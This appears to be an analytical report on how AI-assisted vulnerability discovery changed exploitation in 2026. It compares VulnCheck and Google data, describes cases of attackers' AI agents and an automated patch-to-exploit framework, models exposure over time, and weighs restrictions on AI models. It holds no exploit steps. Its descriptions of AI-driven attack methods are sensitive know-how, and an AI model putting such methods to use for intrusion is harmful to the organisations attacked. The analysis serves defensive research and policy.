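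Two large studies of the period appear to differ on how much exploitation has grown. VulnCheck counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Google's monthly average was two thirds higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025.

### VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026

VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, using evidence from its own decoy machines and dozens of other organizations. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the list gained 495 entries in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. If additions to the list had also grown by 45%, there would have been about 650.

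Attackers also exploited about as many flaws within 31 days of publication as before, with about 200 compared with 196 and 194 in the 2024 and 2025 periods that Garrity chose for comparison.

Garrity then checked how many flaws found with AI had been exploited. He combined his own record of flaws credited to Anthropic with a collection from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. He concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited.

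But the two rates are calculated differently. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the list in the half-year, whatever their age, divided by the number published in that period. Of the 495 additions, 148 had been public for more than a year, so at most 347 could also have been published in the first half of 2026. Leaving out the 148 lowers the overall rate to 1.0% or less. The AI-found flaws were mostly new, so their 1.3% should be compared with this lower figure. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. They may therefore be somewhat more attractive to attackers than other new flaws, or equally attractive.

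The study also came early, since none of the big AI search programs ran for the whole half-year it covered, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Anthropic's began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced theirs in May. In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update, three times the previous record, set in June. Attackers had no time to use those flaws before the study ended, and evidence of an attack often takes months to appear.

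Overall, Garrity thinks the effect so far has been "real but modest" and the danger has been overhyped. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers identify the few flaws worth patching urgently, so a low exploitation rate suits its business.

### Google's study through August

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The group recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

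Counts of disclosed flaws overstate the increase in danger because some open-source projects now assign CVE numbers automatically. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* that about 5,000 of the 2026 CVE entries mention the Linux kernel, and that Google found no exploited zero-day among them. Attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

According to Google's totals, reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), attackers exploited 28 high-risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

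| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (by subtraction) | About 3 | About 7 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Google attributes the growth in exploited flaws mainly to n-days. Attackers used more than twice as many n-days per month as in 2025. Zero-days also increased, accounting for about three of the seven extra flaws a month, and still made up most of the exploited flaws.

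The last two rows show that all of the growth came from flaws that Google rates as high-risk, meaning that an attacker can use them reliably and on a wide scale without major obstacles. Attackers used four times as many of these per month. They also had more to choose from, since high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google attributes this increase to a wider range of affected companies and to companies releasing fixes in batches. Some of the growth could also come from the ratings, if analysts tend to rate a flaw higher once they know of attacks on it.

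Half of the flaws that Google considers likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. But only 4% of these flaws were high-risk, compared with 3% of the others. The main difference in risk was in the share of medium-risk flaws, which was 58% for the likely AI discoveries and 28% for the others.

Google thinks the difference largely reflects which software researchers choose to search with AI agents. People who pay for a search usually choose important software over obscure programs. Google's figures therefore can't show that a model would find more serious flaws than a person searching the same code. The sample is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE number.

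One case shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust released a fix in early February. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. The discovery helped organizations that patched in the first three days but may have hurt slower ones, unless attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend.

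### Why the two studies differ

VulnCheck counted about 83 exploited flaws a month and Google about 18. Part of the gap arises because VulnCheck adds a flaw when evidence of an attack first appears, even if the flaw is years old, while Google's 141 flaws were all disclosed and exploited within the eight months. But limiting VulnCheck's list to flaws attacked within 31 days of publication still leaves about 32 a month.

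The rest of the gap probably comes from what each firm watches and how much evidence it requires. Patchstack and Wordfence, which protect WordPress sites, were the first to report attacks on 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Google relies on its own investigations and on outside reports it considers reliable. Both firms give separate figures for software used to build and run AI systems, which provides a useful check. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in six months, while Google confirmed only a handful in AI-related software over 20 months.

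VulnCheck's list gained about 45 more flaws than in the previous half-year, and Google's average rose by seven a month, or 42 per half-year. The increases are similar in number, but because Google's list is shorter, its increase is two thirds of its usual total, compared with a tenth for VulnCheck. The extra flaws probably aren't the same ones, though, because Google's were all newly disclosed and VulnCheck found little growth in attacks on new flaws.

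Google's study also includes July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that exploitation in Google's data nearly doubled between January and August, so part of the increase may have come after VulnCheck stopped counting. The different dates may not explain why exploitation fell well behind disclosure in VulnCheck's data but roughly kept pace with it in Google's.

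Neither firm counts victims, so their lists don't show how many attacks took place. In late August attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management software. After PaperCut disclosed the flaws, researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organizations. These attacks add at most two flaws to either list, so attacks could multiply while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same.

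### Attacks in which AI left traces

A few investigations give more direct evidence. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. A criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's developers, who released a patch, and thinks it may have prevented the campaign.

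SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had a textbook style and included a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. The criminals also made mistakes that probably kept the exploit from working properly. An attacker who tidied up the code would have left fewer signs, so Google is more likely to identify careless users of AI than careful ones.

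By November, there was evidence of automation at more stages of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an automated framework that investigators found on a server its operator had left exposed. The framework compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully automated attack system in use against real targets.

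The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The stolen data doesn't show how well the framework worked, because the server also held password-guessing tools that could account for some of the thefts. A note in the settings described the project as a pilot. Google hasn't published a success rate or a number of victims.

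In a newer case, suspected China-linked attackers used AI agents to break into a university server through a zero-day flaw in medical-imaging software and gained full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). No patched version was available when the article appeared. The agents succeeded only after a day of failed attempts, Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. CISA soon added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

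This case is better evidence than the May case that attackers' AI can find new flaws, because the agents found and used the flaw during a real break-in. But the target was specialized software, which probably gets far less scrutiny than a browser or a phone, so the case provides little evidence about whether attackers can use AI to find flaws in hardened products.

### Attacks missing from the data

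Garrity's 1,061 flaws and Google's AI-found sample come almost entirely from people who wanted them fixed. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI doesn't report it or credit the model. If investigators detect the attack, the flaw normally enters the records as an ordinary zero-day, with no indication of how the attacker found it.

The 1.3% figure measures how often attackers have exploited flaws that defenders found with AI and then disclosed, so it doesn't count the flaws that attackers find with AI themselves. Suppose attackers had used AI to find 200 flaws in the first half of 2026, and investigators had caught them using 20. VulnCheck's list would have gained 20 zero-days, but the share of AI-found flaws that attackers had exploited would still have been 14 out of 1,061.

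Secret use is a problem for the zero-day counts too. Charrier and colleagues warn that Google's figures may leave out some exploited zero-days and can change as investigators uncover old attacks. The number observed is

*observed zero-days = zero-days in use × share detected*

Google's average count of detected zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. If investigators detected half of the zero-days attackers used in 2025 (an illustrative figure), attackers used 16 a month. The rise to 11 could then mean either that attackers still used 16 and investigators detected 69% of them, or that attackers used about 28 and investigators detected only 40%.

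The share of attacks that are detected could rise or fall. Google says automated attack frameworks are noisy and leave traces, which would raise it. But it would fall if attackers spread to small organizations that don't monitor their systems. If secret exploits still last as long as they did in RAND's data, some of those in use in 2026 could stay unknown into the 2030s.

VulnCheck and Google also cannot count the attacks prevented when a software maker fixes a flaw before any attacker finds it. A low exploitation rate among AI-found flaws could therefore mean that defenders fixed them in time, or that attackers would never have wanted most of them.

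### Predictions the year supports

The best-supported prediction is that AI would make it easier to attack flaws that already have a patch, known as n-days. In laboratory tests in April, a model turned some patches into exploits within a day. Google then recorded a sharp rise in exploited n-days, and its investigators found a framework built to do this automatically. Starting from a patch is also easier than searching for a new flaw. But Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find n-days more efficient with AI. By August, attackers also had twice as many new flaws to choose from, so they might have used more of them even without AI.

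Zero-day counts through July 2026 don't support the prediction of a surge. Google counted 22 in August, but excluding that month, the 2026 average was between nine and ten a month, not far above the eight of 2025. The August count is too far above the average to dismiss as chance, though a single operation can add several flaws, as when attackers combined two in PaperCut. Counts for September through November would show whether August was the start of a rise.

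There is weak evidence that attackers are turning to smaller targets. Website software made up a larger share of the flaws VulnCheck listed as exploited than in earlier years, and the framework Google found was also aimed at websites. But Garrity links an earlier rise in exploited WordPress flaws to security companies that began assigning far more CVE numbers to them. More monitoring of small websites would produce the same pattern as more attacks on them. A count of victims by size would be a better test.

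AI has not yet clearly turned beginners into capable attackers. Some of the exploit code they could download doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws, and many of the code collections that VulnCheck rejected contained no exploit. But the FBI warned in November that attackers had been using one free, AI-driven security-testing tool against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organizations since at least August. The FBI didn't say in the warning how skilled those attackers were.

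Garrity also expects better models to help defenders more than attackers if defenders are given them. His data can't test this, because they contain no record of attacks that a fix prevented. A fairer test would compare software whose makers have searched it heavily for flaws with AI, such as Firefox, with similar software whose makers haven't. If defenders are gaining, attackers should find fewer new zero-days in the first group over the next year or two, even as the total number of exploited flaws rises.

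## A worked forecast of who gains

The attack counts for 2026 cover too few months to show who gains in the long run, but a small model can show which quantities matter most. It starts with 1,000 hidden flaws in widely used software and calculates how long attackers could use each one. Its rates are illustrative, though some are close to measured figures.

### The model and its four cases

At the start, nobody knows about any of the flaws. Attackers as a group find each flaw at a rate of 0.05 a year, and defenders at 0.10. The defenders' rate is somewhat below the 0.145 a year at which outsiders disclosed the exploits in RAND's collection. Defenders disclose each flaw as soon as they find it, and users install the fix 0.2 years (73 days) later. For comparison, if users patched half of their remaining unpatched machines every 43 days, Verizon's median, the average machine would wait 62 days.

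Attackers can use a flaw secretly from the day they find it until defenders find it. They can also use any flaw between its disclosure and its patch, even if they didn't find it themselves. A flaw-year is one flaw that attackers could use for one year.

For the secret period, the chance that attackers find a flaw first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third. Defenders then take another 1 / 0.10 = 10 years on average to find it. The 1,000 flaws therefore produce 1,000 × 1/3 × 10 = 3,333 flaw-years of secret exposure. Defenders eventually disclose every flaw, which adds 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 flaw-years, for a total of about 3,530. With *N* flaws, an attacker rate *a*, a defender rate *d* and a patching time *w*, the formula is

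*exposure = N × [a / (d(a + d)) + w]*

| Case | Before disclosure | After disclosure | Total (rounded) | Share after disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 3,333 | 200 | 3,530 | 6% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 333 | 200 | 530 | 38% |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 8,333 | 200 | 8,530 | 2% |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 48 | 200 | 250 | 81% |

When both sides speed up tenfold, attackers still find a third of the flaws first, but they keep each one secret for an average of one year instead of ten. Total exposure falls by 85%. Faster searching does not reduce the 200 flaw-years of exposure after disclosure, so further gains depend increasingly on faster patching. Halving the patching time would remove 3% of the exposure in the baseline and 19% when both sides are faster. If both sides sped up tenfold again, the total would fall only to about 230 flaw-years.

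Flaw-years measure opportunity, so a flaw that crashes a program counts the same as one that opens a bank's network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict*, points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the extent of damage, the difficulty of attacking and the incentive to attack. He thinks asking which side the balance favors is less useful than asking how to push it toward defense. The model is better suited to the second question, because it shows how much each change would help.

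### More exposure first, less later

The totals hide the order of events. After *t* years, provided that *t* is longer than the patching time, the number of flaws attackers can use is

*N × [e^(−d(t − w)) − e^(−(a + d)t)]*

The first term is the share of flaws not yet patched, and the second is the share that nobody has found.

| Time since the start | Usable flaws, baseline | Usable flaws, both ten times faster |
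| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 43 | 268 |
| 1 year | 62 | 226 |
| 2 years | 94 | 116 |
| 3 years | 118 | 50 |
| 5 years | 146 | 8 |
| 10 years | 152 | Fewer than 1 |

After six months, attackers in the faster case have six times as many flaws to use as in the baseline. The number falls below the baseline after about 2.2 years, but cumulative exposure stays higher for a little over five years. Someone looking only at the first two years would conclude that AI had helped attackers, even though total exposure eventually falls by 85%.

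Almost two thirds of the baseline's 3,530 flaw-years come after the tenth year, when much of the software would be out of use. Over the first ten years, the baseline produces about 1,270 flaw-years and the faster case produces 530, a reduction of 58%.

The early surge is probably too large because attackers in the model start with no flaws to use. Real attackers already know of some that defenders don't, and programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year, as many as defenders find. The software then always has 1,000 flaws that defenders don't know about. Attackers know about 333 of these, and another 20 flaws are public but not yet patched, so attackers can use 353 at any time.

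If both sides become ten times faster, the number of usable flaws rises to about 510 after ten weeks, drops below 353 after about ten months and then settles at 53. The attackers' secret stock doesn't grow, because defenders find its contents as fast as attackers add to it. The whole increase comes from disclosed flaws that users haven't patched. This version fits Google's 2026 counts better, since most of the growth in those counts was in N-days.

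AI also writes code, which could add flaws faster. In this version of the forecast, the rate of new flaws would have to grow 6.6-fold to cancel the long-run gain. Some of the extra flaws may be hard for attackers to reach. Schneier, in an essay listed under *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, notes that outsiders usually can't analyze software that an AI writes for one person or company, unless someone uploads it to a shared library.

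### Changing the assumptions

The next table goes back to the original 1,000 flaws, with no new ones, and counts the first ten years.

| Assumption | Baseline | Both ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 1,268 | 533 |
| Patching slows to one year, but only in the faster case | 1,268 | 1,333 |
| Attackers use only 1% of disclosed flaws | 1,143 | 335 |
| Each flaw-year after disclosure does ten times the harm | 2,399 | 2,333 |
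| A tenth of machines never get a patch | 1,623 | 1,413 |
| Models can't find half of the flaws any faster | 1,268 | 901 |

Slower patching can cancel the whole gain. In the faster case, defenders disclose 632 flaws in the first year, compared with 95 in the baseline, so patching is likely to take longer. If the average patching time rose from 73 days to a little over 11 months, ten-year exposure would match the baseline.

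The third and fourth rows change the forecast in opposite directions. The 1% is roughly the share of flaws cataloged in 2025 that had confirmed attacks by the end of that year, a VulnCheck figure that Pesoli and colleagues cite. Patching would hardly matter if attackers used every flaw they found themselves but only 1% of the disclosed ones. But they presumably don't use all of their own finds, and many more attackers can use a flaw once it is public. The fourth row is probably more accurate for criminals, and the third for spies.

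The most lasting damage comes from machines that never get a patch, because any vulnerability that attackers or defenders find stays open on them. In the fifth row, these machines are a tenth of the total but account for two thirds of the exposure in the faster case.

### Earlier theories

Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws helped at all. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he announced in January 2004 and published in a journal in 2005, he compared disclosing a flaw with keeping quiet about it. Disclosure causes a cost *C_pub*, because attackers learn of the flaw before everyone has patched. Silence causes no harm unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, in which case there is also a cost *C_priv* from the period of secret use. If *p* is the chance of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected cost only when

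*p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub*

If rediscovery is rare, disclosure mostly creates attacks that wouldn't have happened. Rescorla estimated the chance of rediscovery by checking whether software runs out of flaws. He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. In a larger sample of 1,391 flaws, the fastest depletion he could justify was a half-life of about 2.5 years, and he thought even that estimate was biased in favor of disclosure.

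Rescorla's evidence is weaker than it looks. In the model's baseline, discoveries by both sides together fall by only 14% a year, which would be hard to see in such noisy data. New flaws can also hide the benefit of fixing old ones. Daniel Whelan, replying to Rescorla's announcement, compared fixing flaws to bailing out a leaking ship, which keeps the ship afloat even though the water level may not fall. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found depletion of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, but Ozment later noted that in a larger dataset the depletion started later and was slower.

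The larger disagreement is about how long attackers can use a flaw secretly. Rescorla cited an estimate of about a month before someone notices. With that limit, secret exposure in the model's baseline falls from 3,333 flaw-years to about 28. A tenfold increase in defenders' searching then reduces total exposure only from 228 flaw-years to 204, which supports his skepticism. However, the exploits RAND studied stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. Rescorla's assumption may suit a criminal campaign that hits thousands of victims, but it badly understates how long a careful spy agency can use a flaw secretly.

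Rescorla's model and this one both assume that different people find flaws independently. A critic on a mailing list objected that, in his long experience, they do not, and Rescorla (2004) conceded that the question needed more study. Shared AI models add support to the critic's objection because they make rediscovery more likely, which also strengthens the case for disclosure. Rescorla also wrote that faster automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive, and phones and browsers now have such patching.

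In a 2014 speech reproduced by Kill Screen, the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times any competing bid and publish them all. High prices would attract more researchers, and publication would make rivals' stockpiles worthless. In the model, disclosing all 1,000 flaws on the first day gives the lowest total of any case, 200 flaw-years. But attackers could use all 1,000 at once for ten weeks, and makers would have to fix ten years' worth of baseline discoveries in that time.

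Geer said his plan would work only if flaws were sparse, and Schneier's *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* also considered that condition decisive. Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* objected that flaws might be more common than Geer thought. The model shows why the number of flaws matters when an attacker needs only one way in. In the fifth year of the baseline, attackers secretly hold about 13% of the original flaws. If someone had removed 99% of the flaws at the start, leaving ten, total exposure would be 99% lower, but attackers would still have a 76% chance of holding at least one. Cheap AI searching lets software makers try something like Geer's plan without outbidding anyone, but they still can't learn from it how many flaws are left.

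Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, come closest to the model used here. They measure attackers' effort *A* and defenders' effort *D* by the number of flaws each would find, and estimate the number of zero-days attackers end up with as

*A × (N − D) / N*

as long as neither effort exceeds *N*. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, attackers get 90 zero-days when each side finds 100 flaws, 250 when each finds 500, and 90 again when each finds 900.

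The model here adds timing to this pattern. In the original version without new flaws, the attackers' secret stock peaks at 148 whether both sides work at the baseline speed or ten times faster. The peak comes after about eight years at the baseline speed and after about ten months at the faster one. AI therefore moves both sides along the same curve faster, so the danger arrives and ends sooner.

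Garfinkel and Dafoe considered automation's short-run effect ambiguous. They expected it to favor defense decisively only if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers added new ones. They also calculated that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries would help defenders. Their formula covers only discovery, not the patching delay that causes much of the early surge in this forecast.

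### Other forecasts and how to test them

Pesoli and colleagues forecast that the bottleneck will move from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Two of the three work at the bug-finding startup Bynario, but their forecast agrees with the model's rise from 6% to 38% and with the backlogs at curl and Project Glasswing. They want people to track how long it takes to validate and patch reports, and the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' work. Their forecast would be wrong if reports kept growing through 2027 while the time from report to installed fix fell. It would also be doubtful if most new attacks used flaws that defenders had never found, because finding flaws would then still be the bottleneck.

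Several writers expect attackers to gain first. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, warn that AI could tip the balance completely toward attackers, then describe four possible stages of defensive adaptation. AI first helps individual researchers, and companies then make vulnerability research routine. Later, developers find and fix flaws before releasing their software, and finally customers patch other companies' products without waiting for the maker. They call all of this speculation and give no dates, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The most useful test is the order of events, because if the number of exploited zero-days in software that is heavily searched for flaws fell without rising first, attackers would not have gained first there.

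Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think defense will probably win eventually, especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, but that slow patching elsewhere may bring "a few years of constant hacks". Counting attacks separately for each type of product would test this forecast. It would be wrong if attacks on phones and browsers were still rising in 2030, or if attacks on cars, appliances and old banking systems never rose much.

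*The Coming Hackastrophe*, by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, is gloomier. Hanson expects a period, starting within a few years and perhaps lasting a few years, when people can cheaply hack most software in use. He reasons that finding and using holes is much easier than patching them, and that rewriting software securely takes time. Researchers could test his forecast by drawing a random sample of fully updated products each year and publishing the cost of breaking into them, including failed attempts. If breaking into most of them still cost more than ordinary criminals could earn from an attack, the period Hanson expects would not have begun. The sample should be limited to updated products because anyone can already break into many neglected ones.

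*The Collapse*, from the campaign website Zero Day Clock, makes the boldest quantitative forecast. It puts the median time from disclosure to first attack at 771 days in 2018, 84 days in 2021, 6 days in 2023 and four hours in 2024, and describes the decline as an exponential collapse that won't stabilize. Those figures imply that the median halved about every six months. If that rate continued, it would be roughly 14 minutes in 2026. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. The two sources use different lists of flaws, but VulnCheck's result already rules out a general collapse to minutes.

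A fair test would take all the flaws disclosed in one year and recalculate the median three or four years later, after the slow attacks have had time to appear. Even if the median has really collapsed, exposure can't increase much further, because attackers who strike within hours can't get much faster. The model already assumes that attackers can use a flaw the moment it becomes public.

In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos expects defense based on fast patching to collapse when this many flaws are being found, and he recommends building systems that rule out whole classes of attack. In the model, this lowers *N*. Removing 200 of the 1,000 flaws cuts exposure by a fifth at any speed of search, and those 200 never need patching. His forecast would be wrong if organizations that rely mainly on quick updates had no more break-ins in 2027 and 2028 than similar organizations that had redesigned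 their systems.

### Forecasts by type of target

The next table uses separate illustrative rates for each type of target. The "before" figures use the baseline discovery rates with the patching time shown. The "after" figures use the faster rates. Attackers again start with nothing, so the three-year figures probably exaggerate the surge.

| Target | Attackers faster by | Defenders faster by | Patching time | Three years, before and after | Ten years, before and after |
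| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones and browsers | 5 times | 10 times | 0.1 years | 202 → 264 | 1,205 → 300 |
| Business network equipment | 10 times | 3 times | 0.5 years | 296 → 1,122 | 1,453 → 2,391 |
| Open-source libraries | 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 397 → 1,205 | 1,755 → 1,333 |
| Unpatchable devices | 10 times | 10 times | Never | 584 → 2,341 | 4,821 → 9,333 |

**Phones and browsers.** Defenders will probably gain here by 2028. The makers can afford large searches, and most users get updates automatically. The makers have also been removing whole classes of flaw. Ellis reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, as Google wrote more of the system in a safer programming language. He also cites Mark Dowd's count of the parts in an exploit chain that takes full control of an iPhone, which rose from about five in 2015 to about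 ten in 2019. The table gives attackers a smaller speed-up because no one has shown that a model can build such a chain without expert help. The forecast would be wrong if Google counted more exploited zero-days in phones and browsers in 2028 than in 2026, without a large improvement in detection. It would also be wrong if models could cheaply build complete chains against fully updated phones year after year.

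**Business network equipment.** Attackers will probably gain through at least 2028. Pesoli and colleagues report that business products already accounted for 48% of the 90 exploited zero-days Google counted in 2025. Ellis argues that makers of firewalls and gateways haven't invested in defenses on the scale of Apple and Google. Their customers also have to interrupt a working network to install an update. The table's result depends heavily on the assumption that defenders speed up only threefold. If they matched the attackers' tenfold increase, ten-year exposure would fall to about 830. If the number of exploited flaws in these products falls two years in a row while their makers disclose more flaws, the forecast was too pessimistic.

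**Open-source libraries.** Anyone can search public code, so both attackers and defenders speed up a great deal. Fixes spread more slowly because every product that contains a library has to adopt them. Ellis says maintainer review, release, repackaging and adoption can take months or years. New versions of popular libraries will probably have fewer serious flaws by 2028, while attacks on products with old copies keep rising until then. Small projects will do worse unless someone pays for the work. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies check their own findings and write patches before contacting the maintainers of libraries they depend on. The forecast would be wrong if attacks on old copies stayed flat while disclosures rose, or if serious flaws kept turning up in new versions at the 2026 rate despite repeated searches.

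Attackers gain from unpatchable devices for as long as the devices stay in use. Geer said in 2014 that the code in cheap home routers was four to five years old on average, and that many makers could no longer rebuild it. Searching for vulnerabilities has become easier since then, and Ellis cites an AI system that found 140 zero-days in the built-in software of internet-connected devices.

Disclosure increases the danger to these devices because it alerts attackers to flaws that can't be patched. If defenders said nothing, the baseline's ten-year exposure would be 2,131 flaw-years instead of 4,821. Secrecy would protect much less if attackers were ten times faster, reducing exposure only from 9,333 flaw-years to 8,013. Geer proposed that any device without a way to receive updates should stop working by a fixed date. In the faster-attacker case, retiring devices after five years instead of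 ten would cut exposure from 9,333 flaw-years to 4,334, provided that their replacements could be patched.

Counting flaws probably overstates the change for this group, since a router with ten known flaws isn't ten times as easy to break into as a router with one. Attackers could already get into many old devices and may have had no use for more of them. If attacks on discontinued devices stay flat through 2028 while published exploits for them multiply, that would mean a shortage of flaws wasn't limiting attackers.

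## Where restrictions on AI models would matter most

AI companies and governments can also change the forecast by limiting who may use the strongest models and for what. A restriction can make attacks more expensive, or it can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get equally good tools. Its value depends on which attackers it affects and how soon they can get a similar model elsewhere.

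### How much a restriction costs an attacker

An attacker who loses access to a model can switch to the next-cheapest method, so the restriction costs them at most the difference in cost. In April 2026, Mythos Preview turned Linux patches into exploits for under $2,000 each. In 2017, the RAND team estimated the labor for a typical exploit at about $30,000. The comparison is rough because RAND's figure includes finding the flaw, but it suggests that an attacker who has to hire a person instead pays up to about $28,000 more.

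The richest buyers would hardly notice that sum, which is 1.4% of the $2 million that Operation Zero promised Williams for Item 2 and 0.4% of Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone chain. For a criminal who makes $5,000 per victim (an illustrative figure), it raises the number of victims needed to pay for the exploit from one to six. But a criminal who can instead buy access to a suitable company network for $2,726 would pay only about $700 more than for the $2,000 exploit.

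Higher costs should therefore slow attackers most when they need exploits, can't afford specialists and have no cheaper way in. This is an inference from prices, and better models could change it. If a model could build a full phone exploit chain for $50,000, restricting the model would make little difference to agencies that already pay millions, but it would stop poorer governments and new spyware firms from getting such chains.

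### How much a head start removes

A head start works differently, because a patched flaw is gone for rich and poor attackers alike. Suppose defenders get a new model *H* years before attackers do. They find each hidden flaw at a rate of *d* a year, and users install the fix *w* years later. When the head start ends, the share of the original flaws that users have patched is

*share removed = 1 − e^(−d(H − w))*

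as long as *H* is greater than *w*. The table uses the forecast's faster defender rate, *d* = 1, and its patching time of 0.2 years (73 days). Both are illustrative.

| Head start | Share of flaws found | Share found and patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 8% | 0% |
| 90 days | 22% | 5% |
| 4 months | 28% | 12% |
| 6 months | 39% | 26% |
| 7 months | 44% | 32% |
| 1 year | 63% | 55% |

The first 73 days of a head start remove no vulnerabilities from users' software, because no fix has reached users yet. A six-month head start would also remove none for a project with so many reports that each fix takes six months to reach users.

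Open-weight models limit how long a head start can last. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, in which defenders could remove 12% to 32% of the flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said on June 2 that it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after it first gave that model to defenders. Defenders could remove 37% to 62% of the flaws in that time. The institute measured a gap, whereas Anthropic made a forecast about its competitors, so the shorter range is safer for planning. The gap may be longer for writing complete exploits, which Kimi K3 couldn't do.

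In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that defenders had a "limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes this window as a matter of months. Some of the signers sell security products, but the lag supports their estimate. Each more capable model gives defenders a new window, but only for the flaws that earlier models couldn't find.

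A head start for defenders reduces attackers' opportunities by less than the table might suggest, because attackers can still use each flaw between its disclosure and its patch. In the forecast's case where both sides are ten times faster, attackers get 533 flaw-years in total. If attackers stay at their old speed for the first six months while defenders speed up at once, the total falls to 417. A year's head start lowers it to 348. Halving the patching time with no head start gives 433, so faster patching reduces the total nearly as much as six months of exclusive access, and its benefit doesn't end when an open-weight model catches up with the restricted ones.

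### Which tasks to restrict

The next table ranks four tasks by how much a restriction would help against criminals and spies with small budgets, allowing for what defenders would lose. The ranking is an inference from prices, costs and patching times, and no one has tested it directly.

| Task | What defenders would lose | When a restriction helps most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Turning a patch into an exploit | Tests of whether the patch works, and help in detecting attacks | The first weeks after each patch |
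| 2. Attacking many networks | Little, if authorized testers keep access | For as long as attackers lack a similar model |
| 3. Writing exploits for unpatched flaws | Proof that a reported flaw is serious | Until makers have fixed the flaws |
| 4. Finding flaws | Their main way of knowing what to fix | A few months, while defenders keep access |

Restrictions would matter most for turning patches into exploits, because a patch saves the attacker most of the work of finding the flaw and the danger is greatest while most machines are still unpatched. At the 30-day patching rate used earlier, delaying the first attack from day 1 to day 30 cuts exposure by about half. The restriction could lapse for each flaw once most users have installed the fix, so researchers could study older patches freely.

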